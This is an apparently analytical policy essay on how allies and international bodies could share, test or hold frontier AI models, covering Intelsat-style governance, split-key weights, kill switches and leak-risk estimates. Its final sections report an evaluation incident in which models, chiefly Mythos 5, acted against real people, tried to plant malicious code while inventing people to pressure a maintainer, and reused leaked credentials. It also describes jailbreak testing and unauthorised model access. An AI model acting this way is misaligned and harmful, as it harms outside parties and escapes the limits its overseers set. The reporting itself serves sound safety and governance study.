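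| Notice before withdrawal, from the 1958 agreement | An ally would keep its access for a fixed period after a decision to end it | The home government would want an exception for emergencies |

Originator control would need particular care. Suppose the British government's cyber defenders use Mythos to find a flaw in a German company's software. If the United States controlled everything the model produced, the British would need American permission to warn the company. An agreement could avoid this by restricting transfers of the model but letting users report flaws to whoever can fix them. It would also have to limit distillation, which could otherwise give a third country much the same abilities.

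The restrictions of 2026 were unusual compared with UKUSA's rule on reserved material. The June directive barred foreign nationals from an entire commercial product, much as a NOFORN marking bars them from a secret document. The September request also covered whole models. Under a rule closer to UKUSA's, American officials could have withheld their own test results while letting British examiners run the same model on British systems. They would also have had to tell Britain what they were withholding and get its agreement.

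### Where the comparisons fail

When Congress ended nuclear cooperation, Washington could stop sending new information to British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but it could not take back what they had already learned. Even now, an American decision to end nuclear cooperation would put Britain's deterrent at risk over the long term rather than immediately, because the Royal Navy already has missiles in its submarines. An ally can lose access to a hosted model much faster. Canada's cyber centre lost Mythos within hours and could keep only what the model had already found.

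A notice period would therefore be more valuable for a model than for nuclear information. It would also be harder to obtain, because the ability to switch off access immediately is one reason the home government might agree to share a dangerous model at all. An ally that held the weights would be closer to Britain's position after 1946.

A government's ability to promise access also depends on who owns the technology. The McMahon Act made a government commission the owner of fissionable material and of nearly all the plants that produced it, so Washington could promise to share what it controlled. Washington does not own Mythos, so a treaty that promised it to Britain would need a law or contract obliging Anthropic to supply it. But Anthropic has foreign customers to defend, which the commission did not.

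A model also loses its value much faster than a bomb design. Britain could use what it learned in 1958 for decades, but ENISA waited three months for Mythos 5, and by then Anthropic had released its successor. Sixty days before Congress was a reasonable delay for a nuclear agreement, but if every new model waited that long, an ally might receive each one when it was close to obsolete. To avoid that, legislators would have to approve a class of models and recipients in advance, then let officials add new releases quickly.

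Some scholars think comparing AI to nuclear weapons is misleading. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, argued in 2018 that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon, because it has many uses and private companies drive much of its development. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting powerful AI to a few holders would be hard to enforce and would make society less resilient. On this view, governments that treat models like bombs are more likely to keep defensive tools from the hospitals and companies that need them.

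These objections count more against the assumption that a few governments can keep AI to themselves for decades than against the lesson about legislatures. Congress can override a president's private promise about software as easily as one about plutonium. Satellite systems, such as the jointly owned Intelsat network or GPS, the American navigation system, may still be a better comparison for the technology itself. GPS has military and civilian uses, and the United States can degrade the service for others without recovering any equipment. It deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. European governments went on to build their own system, Galileo, even after the Americans had stopped.

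## How an international body could receive or hold access

Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, has proposed that governments develop and own advanced AI through a body similar to Intelsat, an organisation that launched communications satellites for its members. European governments owned part of Intelsat from 1964, whereas they had no share in running GPS. Other proposals would give an international body a much smaller role. The international bodies that already work on AI mostly test models or compare testing methods.

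### Tester, user and custodian

An international body governed by several states could play any of three roles. As a **tester**, it examines a frontier model and tells its members how dangerous the model is. As a **user on its members' behalf**, it runs the model for them, for example to search hospital networks for security flaws, and passes on what it finds. As a **custodian**, it holds the model weights and decides who may run them.

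The roles differ most when the home government withdraws access. If Washington repeated its June directive, a tester would keep its old reports but could not examine the next model. A body that used a hosted model would have only the flaws it had already found, as Canada's cyber security centre did in June. A custodian with its own chips outside the United States could keep running the model it held.

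Since 2019, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has kept low-enriched uranium for reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, as a reserve for member states whose normal supply fails. An international body could hold a frontier AI model in a similar way. But unlike uranium, a stored model loses much of its value within months, so the body would need a right to each new version.

If the body uses the AI itself, it has to choose whose networks to search first and whom to tell about a flaw. It could report every flaw to the software's maintainers and all affected members at once. Some intelligence agencies would dislike such a rule because members could never save a flaw for spying, but without one, few governments would let the body into their systems.

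### The bodies that already test

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

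The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has no models of its own and no right to access anyone else's. In its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had already published, on standard sets of questions. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes how the three teams recorded small choices, such as how much randomness to allow in the answers, to see why their scores differed. Another exercise, described in the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

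In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, which explains how to choose benchmarks, keep logs and draw out a model's full abilities. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also mentions a Canadian paper on what evaluators should publish. The paper favours openness but would withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about weapons and details of jailbreaks.

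This work makes it easier for one institute to trust another's findings. If AISI found a dangerous ability in a model that Kenya's institute had never seen, common methods would help the Kenyans judge the result. But in the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, members promised to share results only "as appropriate". Membership also did not help AISI when it had no access to Mythos 5.1.

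The European Union's AI Office has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand access to a general-purpose model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, as the European Commission's *Article 92* sets out. Under a draft of the detailed rules, officials could also ask to see model weights and the machines that host them, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

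The Union did not need the home government's agreement for any of this, because its power comes from controlling its own market. A world body has no market of its own, so it would need member states to restrict access to theirs on its behalf.

### What Intelsat was

In 1962 Congress created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to build a global satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed the interim agreements that set up Intelsat. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell Intelsat's history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

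Intelsat's members put in capital and paid for the service they used. In return they received satellite links, a share of the profits and free access to the technical data. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Votes depended on expected use, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1 per cent, partly because long domestic calls to places such as Hawaii counted, and the agreements guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. But on fourteen important matters it needed another 12.5 per cent from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European state had to agree. After 60 days of deadlock, the extra requirement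 for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, dropped to 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it indefinitely.

The United States lost control of Intelsat, as its negotiators had expected. To get favourable terms quickly, they had promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later, when Europe's technology would be better. That agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979 and made it easier for regions to launch their own systems. By the time it took effect, the United States had got the early decisions it cared about most, above all the choice of a type of satellite that could serve poor countries as well as rich ones. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competition had weakened its position and the end of the Cold War had removed the main American reason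 for supporting it.

Hadshar and MacAskill infer that a group of states can build a strategically important technology together, and that the leading state may gain more this way than by acting alone. They think weighted votes can give the United States primary control while leaving allies real influence over the biggest decisions. They also recommend starting with a few countries and an interim agreement, because Intelsat's founders took only two years to get from an American law to a signed agreement. They do not argue that governments should centralise AI development.

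Intelsat is good evidence about sharing a commercial service but weaker evidence about sharing a model that can break into networks. Armed forces built separate satellites for their secret traffic, and American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information about those satellites. The United States' later loss of control over Intelsat may also be hard to repeat. Europe gained bargaining power because its engineers were catching up, and Hadshar and MacAskill accept that the United States would have less reason to trade away later influence if its lead in AI were growing.

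### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill turned the precedent into a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He offers the details as a starting point for criticism and expects many of them to be wrong.

The plan has nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence, and the other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later. He concedes that such a small group is unrepresentative.

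| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, half divided equally and half by population | Unclear |
| Other members, who buy in stages | 23% | Countries only; companies and individuals get profits but no vote |

A country is in good standing if it has not attacked a member or trained a very large model without permission. The draft treaty sets the training limit at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, though the organisation could change this limit. A country in good standing could buy access to models that the project had opened to outsiders, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with countries that are neither members nor in good standing.

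The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. It would own the resulting models so, unlike the US government, it could promise its members access directly.

The draft treaty gives members profits, influence over decisions and the right to buy advanced chips, as well as everything that countries in good standing receive, but it does not promise them early use of new models. A British agency that wanted the newest model before its general release would need the organisation's agreement.

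The votes a request needs depend on how the organisation classifies it. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could take them alone. Decisions listed as major need two-thirds. The list includes choosing the company, limiting the values and loyalties that developers may build into the AI, deploying a model and releasing its weights. It does not mention internal use before deployment. If American officials treated the NSA's work with an unreleased model as internal use, the United States could approve it alone and refuse the same use to Britain. To stop a few insiders from holding a capability alone, the founders would have to add internal use to the list.

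### Counting the votes

The list protects the allies only if the United States cannot reach two-thirds by itself. Whether it can depends on which shares count.

| Equity that counts | US share of the vote | Can the US reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52 ÷ 100 = 52% | No; with all eight other founders it has 67% |
| All except the 23%, if companies hold it | 52 ÷ 77 = 67.5% | Yes |
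| Only the founders' shares | 52 ÷ 67 = 77.6% | Yes |

If all equity counts, the nine founders together hold a third of a percentage point more than the required two-thirds. If the eight smaller founders hold equal stakes of just under 2 per cent each, losing any one of them would leave the rest short, and they would need votes from other shareholders.

If companies buy the 23 per cent, however, and the organisation leaves their voteless shares out of the count, the United States has more than two-thirds of the counted votes without any ally. The last row assumes that countries in good standing have no vote either. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members would only collect profits.

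The treaty text does not settle the matter. It ties votes to equity and denies them to companies, but does not define the total used to calculate two-thirds. Selling the 23 per cent in stages makes this worse, because much of it would have no owner in the early years. Unless unsold shares counted towards the total, the United States would begin with at least 67.5 per cent of the votes, whoever bought those shares later.

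By the count in the second row, other countries would need to buy only a little more than 1 per cent of the equity to bring the United States below two-thirds. But excluding a willing applicant and amending the treaty are both major decisions, so a government that started above two-thirds could turn away the buyers who would bring it below that threshold, or rewrite the rules.

As a second safeguard, the main text of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The United States would have to persuade five of the other eight, so any four of them could block it, such as the four smaller Five Eyes members or the four chip suppliers. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the vote. On two of the three counts above, it would therefore let the United States take every major decision alone. Allies who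 wanted the influence MacAskill intends for them should insist on the founders' rule, and on a clause that prevents its removal without their consent.

However the votes are counted, the United States can block any proposal with its 52 per cent share, so the allies cannot force it to act. They can use their votes to restrain American use of a model, but not to make the organisation share one.

### Split weights and kill switches

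A government that is about to break a treaty may ignore the votes, so MacAskill adds two physical safeguards in case the United States seizes the project's data centres once it has what it wants.

The first is to encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part of the key, so that two-thirds of the founders must agree to unlock them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests doing this with Shamir's Secret Sharing. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and six determine a more complicated curve. An engineer chooses a curve of that last kind whose height at zero is the secret key, then gives each of the nine founders a different point on it. Any six founders can combine their points to work out the curve and find the key. Five founders learn nothing about the key, because their points fit every possible key.

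Founders would have unequal votes, but the mathematics would give them equal power to unlock the weights. Six allies could therefore unlock them without the United States, even though the treaty would forbid them to release the model over American objections. The plan also puts half of the project's computing capacity in the other founders' countries, so they might be able to run the model. This is the only part of the design that could give allies a working model against Washington's wishes. American negotiators would probably notice, and could ask for enough extra points to make US consent necessary.

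Splitting the weights also protects them less when the model is in use. To run the model, a data centre needs the weights in usable form, and whoever controls the building might then copy them. To prevent this, the founders would need hardware that hides the weights from the data centre's own operators. MacAskill proposes the scheme only if it proves technically feasible.

The second safeguard is a kill switch in every data centre, accessible to the leaders of all the founding countries. The plan does not specify whether one leader could use it alone; if one could, New Zealand's leader could shut down machines in Texas. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a more flexible version. Each country regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which keep running as long as enough messages arrive. With nine countries and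 a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to withhold their messages to stop the machines.

A kill switch lets its holder threaten to shut down a model but does not give it access. If Canada had held one in June, it could have denied Mythos to the Americans but could not have restored its own cyber centre's use of the model. A kill switch would be more useful against a lasting seizure than a two-week interruption, because few governments would destroy a project they partly owned over a dispute that might soon end.

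Forethought also concedes that the United States might refuse shared switches. Under an alternative arrangement, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. The United States would keep the half on its territory, so this would weaken an American defection but not prevent it.

### An allied partnership with an inspectorate

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes two institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). An International AI Agency would carry out tests and inspections, and a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies would build the models.

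The agency would set safety standards, check that developers followed them and help poorer countries benefit. Belfield expects it to grow out of the network of testing institutes and the international AI summits. At first it might only compare what companies had promised with what they published. Later it could monitor large data centres remotely, and eventually send inspectors. Under a separate agreement, states without an approved system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips, which would give states a reason to cooperate.

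His model for the partnership is the F-35 fighter aircraft, which the United States developed with Britain, Canada, Australia and several other allies. Countries joined at one of three levels based on how much they paid, and their level determined how much technology they received and when. A similar arrangement for AI would replace a single period of exclusive access with access for each country in turn, according to its level.

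Belfield gives the allies less formal power than MacAskill does. He considers decisions by consensus, by equal votes and by votes weighted by contribution, and finds that each risks gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He therefore expects the United States to decide after notifying or consulting its partners. The computing clusters would be in the United States, under American security. An unhappy ally could complain or leave, but leaving would end both its contribution and its access.

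He ranks the allied partnership above both a purely private and a purely American project for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, but last for feasibility. These are his own judgements, and some of them rely on allies acting as a check, which is harder when they have no vote. Allies would at least have to know when a large training run was starting and what tests had found, and that knowledge would make a secret monopoly more difficult. The partnership might keep allies informed nearly as well as Intelsat for AGI would, but it is a weaker guarantee of access.

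### Shareholders instead of member states

In Bostrom's open global investment model, companies continue to build AI and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, which would avoid the need for a new international organisation. One version has three classes of share, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. Anyone could buy the first class, while the other two might go only to citizens of countries that accepted common safety rules. A single foreign country might own as much as 20 per cent of the company.

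Part of his case is that American law protects property more firmly than it protects treaties. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, much as the McMahon Act overrode the wartime promises to Britain, but the constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes property, even from a foreign owner. The model also needs no treaty negotiations, and private investors would supply much of the money.

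But a share carries a claim to profits and a vote at company meetings, with no right to use the product. Bostrom's design is therefore better at sharing wealth than at guaranteeing access. If the British government had owned a fifth of Anthropic in June 2026, the directive would still have cut off Britain's cyber defenders. Directors might lobby harder for a large foreign shareholder, but they would still have to obey an export order. Bostrom recognises that Washington might restrict sales abroad and that rivals might therefore keep building their own models.

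### A project under the United Nations

A project run by the United Nations would have the widest membership and the best chance of including China. Forethought still prefers a coalition of democracies, because a UN project would be less feasible, would require more concessions to authoritarian governments and could stall in the Security Council. American officials made a similar choice in 1962 when they kept the satellite talks out of the UN, because they feared Soviet delay and expected developing countries to demand one vote each.

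Bostrom adds that secrets would be hard to protect with staff from nearly 200 countries. He also points out that in 2024 the UN's own advisers asked only for a scientific panel, help for countries with less expertise and better coordination. Those are useful tasks for a body that informs its members, but none requires custody of a model.

An inspectorate could have a wide membership even if a development project could not. By Belfield's count, 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to the IAEA, although most of them do not own any of the facilities it inspects. An AI inspectorate could warn all its members about a dangerous model without giving any of them the model.

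| Design | Role of the shared body | Who decides on access | What a member can do if Washington refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing testing network | Develops common testing methods | Developers and the home government | Use other members' published findings |
| International AI Agency | Tester and inspector | Under Belfield's plan, domestic regulators at first | Withhold chips, if it makes them |
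| Allied partnership | Developer and custodian | Washington, after consultation | Complain or withdraw |
| Intelsat for AGI | Owner and custodian | The US alone for ordinary decisions; two-thirds for major ones | Use a kill switch; with five other founders, unlock the weights |
| Open global investment | None necessary | The company, within American law | Vote its shares or sue over lost property |
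| UN-led project | Potentially all three roles | Depends on the charter | Depends on the charter |

### Deadlock and delay

States that share control can block one another. Four founders of Intelsat for AGI could delay a model that hospitals urgently needed, perhaps to win a concession on something else. MacAskill would limit the allies' influence to a few decisions and leave the rest to Washington. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) makes this idea central to the plan.

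That reduces deadlock, but releasing a model is one of the few decisions on the list. Intelsat's 60-day rule is a better remedy, because it let objectors delay a decision and then made the decision easier to pass. For AI, the period would have to be much shorter. The founders could also set different rules for different uses. Named defensive agencies might receive each model automatically unless two-thirds of the founders objected, while releasing the weights would still need two-thirds in favour. Forethought reports that Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously, which is mildly encouraging.

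The time needed to negotiate a treaty is a harder problem. Two years was quick for a satellite treaty, but Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within a five-month period in 2026. Intelsat's founders also had a head start, because COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before anyone signed the agreements. An AI project would have to raise enormous sums, hire a developer and persuade its rivals to stop their largest training runs. If AI that could do most human work arrived within a year or two, as some forecasters now expect, a treaty might come too late to govern its development.

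As a first step, members of the existing testing network could agree to share the results of tests on unreleased models while diplomats negotiated something larger. Belfield points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power plants. The agency took decades to acquire its present authority. An interim agreement on testing could be ready soon, but setting up an international custodian would probably take longer.

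### Capture, and the price of American membership

The largest member could also dominate an international body so thoroughly that the body merely carried out that country's policy under an international name. In MacAskill's plan, the United States would have most of the votes and half the computers, and the contractor would probably be an American company. He replies that the realistic alternative may be an American project in which the allies have no votes, so some influence over the most important decisions would be an improvement.

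That is a fair comparison if the influence is real. It is less convincing if Washington can reach two-thirds of the vote alone, or if the allies give up their own frontier training, one of their few alternatives, in exchange for votes that change nothing. A founder should therefore compare membership with both complete exclusion and what it could get by bargaining separately.

The United States would have to give up some control over models its companies already build. According to Forethought, it might gain money from allies, foreign researchers, secure supplies of chips and some protection against a takeover by its own leaders. Allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines, close their markets or build a rival project. Belfield doubts the threat of a rival project, because Japan and South Korea depend on American military protection.

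The United States took part in Intelsat to win over developing countries during the Cold War and to stop AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, from building a system that served only rich countries. Money was not the motive, since COMSAT's share sale attracted more buyers than it needed, and the United States had the technology to go ahead alone. Competition with China could now give it a similar motive to share access. If unpredictable American restrictions push foreign governments towards Chinese models, a shared organisation would be a way to keep them as partners. But the administration showed little sign of thinking this way when it refused Britain an exemption in June.

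MacAskill thinks the project is more likely to happen if American leaders believe that AI may soon improve explosively, but he considers it more likely that they will expect less dramatic progress. In that case, he expects the chance to share costs to matter relatively more. He has also become more hesitant about the project itself, partly because ordinary commercial pressure may do more to make AI safe than he once expected.

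The features of membership that would attract Washington are largely the ones that make it less valuable to allies. A majority of the votes, daily control and data centres on American soil would reassure Washington, but giving six foreign founders the power to unlock the weights would alarm it. Both sides might accept a right for a shared body to test new models. Washington would give up little, and the allies would get information they cannot now count on, though the right to test would not let them use the models to defend their networks.

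## How adding recipients changes the security risk

Allied and multilateral designs give more governments access to American models, and each new recipient adds another place where security can fail. Forethought weighs this danger against the risk of a coup. The size of the danger depends heavily on what the recipient gets. British examiners who send questions to a model on the developer's servers can lose far less than an agency that keeps the weights in its own data centre.

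### What can go wrong

**Theft of the weights** is the hardest loss to repair, but a recipient can lose them only if it has a copy. Someone who took over an account on a hosted model could still try distillation, which means training another model on the hosted model's answers. That would produce an imitation at best, and the developer might notice the large number of queries.

**Exposure of what the model can do** may help a rival decide what to build or which safeguards to attack, but it is often the least serious of the dangers. In April 2026 AISI tested an early version of Mythos and published the main results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In three of ten attempts, the model took over a simulated company network, a job that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. By publishing these results, AISI warned defenders without showing anyone how to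 repeat the attack. A leaked description of a working jailbreak would do much more harm.

If a list of software vulnerabilities found by a frontier model leaks, it can help attackers who have never used the model. The list stays dangerous until the software's maintainers fix the flaws and users install the updates.

A recipient can use a model offensively even if the model never leaks. An allied intelligence service with permission to use the model might use it against a company or government that Washington did not want targeted, or against American networks.

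The home government can also leak, and its allies can be harmed as a result. In 2017 a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote at the time that the attackers had used tools stolen from the US National Security Agency.

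### The arithmetic of one more recipient

A simple model shows how the risk grows. Suppose every recipient has the same probability p of a serious leak in a year, and a leak at one has no effect on the others. One recipient gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and n recipients all do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table assumes that p is 2 per cent. That figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one.

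| Recipients | A group of about this size | Chance of at least one serious leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The home government | 2% |
| 5 | The Five Eyes | 9.6% |
| 9 | The founders of Intelsat for AGI | 16.6% |
| 30 | The European Union's members and three other states | 45.5% |

Longer access raises the chance of a leak in the same way as adding governments. One government that holds a model for five years has the same 9.6 per cent chance of a leak as five governments that hold it for one year. If nine governments had access for only 30 days, the chance would be about 1.5 per cent, lower than for one government over a year.

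The table leaves out the developer, which has the model before anyone else. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, puts security at the leading companies at about level 3 on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. That level should disrupt criminal groups and insiders, but not attackers with the resources of a state. If the developer had a 10 per cent chance of a leak, the total would be 11.8 per cent with one recipient and 18.6 per cent with five. Going from one recipient to five would then multiply the total by about 1.6, instead of by nearly five when the developer is left out.

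Developers are trying to reduce their own part of the risk. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tightened isolation, encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored everything the model did. As the developer's security improves, recipients account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

### Why the simple model fails

Some recipients are more likely to leak than others. Suppose four of five governments each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking and the fifth has a 10 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of them leaks is 13.5 per cent. Excluding the fifth government would reduce this to 3.9 per cent, while excluding one of the others would reduce it only to 12.7 per cent. Nine careful governments can therefore be safer than five that include a careless one.

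Recipients' risks of a leak are also linked, because they share contractors, software and enemies. Anthropic announced the limited release of Mythos on 7 April 2026, and a small group of outsiders gained access to it the same day. They were still using it regularly when Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed the breach two weeks later. The group reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It guessed where to find Mythos online partly from details leaked in an earlier breach at a second supplier, the AI training start-up Mercor, as IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) explains.

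The outsiders reportedly did not use Mythos for hacking, and Anthropic found no sign that they had got beyond the contractor's systems. No allied government was involved. But a group of hobbyists gained access to a tightly restricted model on the first day of its release, so 2 per cent a year looks optimistic for some recipients.

Connections between recipients can make the total risk higher or lower than the formula predicts. If thirty governments relied on one contractor and nothing else could fail, they would have the same 2 per cent chance of a leak as one government, but all thirty might be compromised together. If their leaks never coincided, the chances would add up to 60 per cent. So when each of thirty recipients has a 2 per cent risk, the total could be anywhere from 2 to 60 per cent. A leak at one recipient can also raise the risk at another, as the Mercor breach did for Mythos.

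### What RUSI's study found

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) looks more closely at how the risks vary with the kind of access. RUSI published the study in May, with support from Google. It draws on 39 experts from AI companies, testing organisations, government and cyber security, and on three online workshops between October and December 2025. Participants and other specialists reviewed the drafts.

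Hurel and colleagues considered only closed models, whose weights are not public, and only access by private evaluators and independent researchers. They left out government regulators, so their findings apply to AISI or ENISA only by analogy.

Their matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps an attacker but is not the main route, and "low" means it contributes little. The ratings come from published research, known incidents and the experts' judgement. They are not probabilities, so they cannot be used as values for p. The table below shows part of the matrix.

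| What the outsider can do | Theft of the model | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Harmful use | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model questions | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium | Low |
| Read the weights and other internals | High | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |
| Change the weights or safety controls | Medium | High | High | High | Medium |
| See test data and results | Not rated | Low | Medium | Low | High |
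| Reach the computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

Every kind of access carried some risk. The ability to change a model was the most dangerous overall, while asking it questions and seeing test results were the least dangerous. Stolen credentials and accounts left open after a project ends made the other risks worse, whatever the evaluator's task. Access to the computers that run the model rated high for both of these problems, partly because it is the hardest to detect and revoke.

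These findings weaken an ally's case for holding the weights. Its engineers could read the model, change it and control the machines it ran on, so the arrangement would combine the most serious risks in the matrix. An ally that only queried a hosted model would mainly add the risks in the top row.

But tighter restrictions make testing less useful. An examiner who can only ask a model questions may misjudge why it behaves as it does, and Hurel and colleagues think full access to its internals probably gives the most accurate assessment. AISI needs more access than an ordinary customer for the same reason, and the form of access that is safest for the developer might leave AISI unable to find important faults.

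Some of the recommended controls, such as confidentiality clauses, would also work less well on governments. A company can sue a private evaluator that breaks such a clause, but it would struggle to sue the British government over something an intelligence service did in secret, or even to find out about it. Technical controls, such as credentials that expire automatically, do not depend on legal action.

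### Hosted access and copies of the weights

The Mythos breach looks mild compared with the leak of Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023, Meta distributed LLaMA, including the weights, to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Meta could not recall it. The outsiders who reached Mythos could use the model but had no copy of it, so Anthropic could cut off their access. These are only two cases, but they show how much the form of access can change the consequences of trusting the wrong person.

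If the developer hosts the model on its own servers, giving more governments access doesn't increase the number of copies. A thief would still have to attack the developer to get the weights, and each added government would give him few new ways to do so if its account can only send questions to the model. MacAskill's split key would mainly protect stored copies.

Logging helps the developer notice misuse early. A sudden rise in queries might indicate distillation, and a login from an unexpected place might indicate a stolen account. But governments have reason to object to complete logs. A complete log of a British agency's work would show which British systems it considered weak, which would also make the log worth stealing. As a compromise, the developer could see how much each account was used, while the agency kept the contents of its queries for its own inspectors.

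A shared facility would let analysts from several countries use the model in one guarded building. Nine governments would then need to protect one set of machines instead of nine, which could bring the risk of a technical breach closer to that of a single recipient. But each country would still send people who could carry secrets home, and a successful attack could expose every member's findings at once unless they stored them separately.

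**Limits on use** can reduce the risk from both leaks and deliberate misuse. For example, an agreement could allow twenty named engineers to scan Britain's hospital networks until a fixed date. They would have fewer flaws in foreign systems to leak and no permission to look for targets abroad. If they also had to report each flaw promptly to whoever could repair it, a stolen list of flaws would stop being useful sooner.

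Giving an ally access to a hosted model instead of the weights does little by itself to prevent offensive use, because an intelligence agency does not need the weights to look for flaws in someone else's software. The developer could enforce limits by monitoring the agency's use of the hosted model, if their contract allowed monitoring. If the agency ran a copy in its own data centre, American officials would have to rely on the ally's assurances and their own intelligence to know whether it respected those limits.

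### An accident at a trusted tester

Testing at AISI led to an accident in July 2026 without any leak or misuse by staff. AISI had set seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks and run it 122 times. In ten runs, models went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

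AISI had given the models open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. It had not told the models to avoid people outside the exercise. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to complete within its limits, but Mythos 5 sometimes misbehaved even when the instructions were correct.

The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on the 28th. Staff stopped every run within an hour. Monitoring designed for the exercise might have caught the problem days earlier. AISI admitted that it had judged the risk acceptable for older models and had not reconsidered soon enough. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that AISI's estimate of how long capabilities took to double had fallen from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months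 by February.

Hosting could not have prevented this accident, because AISI's examiners did not need the weights to cause it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes it as one of several incidents across the sector, and American developers had accidents too. AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and got help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It resumed most testing around the start of October.

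Each additional team that runs such tests adds another chance of an accident. However, the formula is a poor guide to the total risk because even separate runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol also used a credential that another company's agent had left in public.

### What a second tester finds

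But an ally with access may also find a fault in time for the developer to fix it. The best evidence for this is AISI's record of finding vulnerabilities in every system it had tested by December 2025. AISI also found that safeguards were improving. Its experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later of two models released six months apart.

In 2026 AISI's testers took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reported that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The test was useful to OpenAI, and it would have been more useful if AISI had had a right to test the final version.

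Repeated access has shown how quickly a test result can go out of date. In April Mythos failed to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version completed it in three of ten attempts a month later. The newer version also succeeded in six of ten attempts on the company network, double the earlier rate. In September AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

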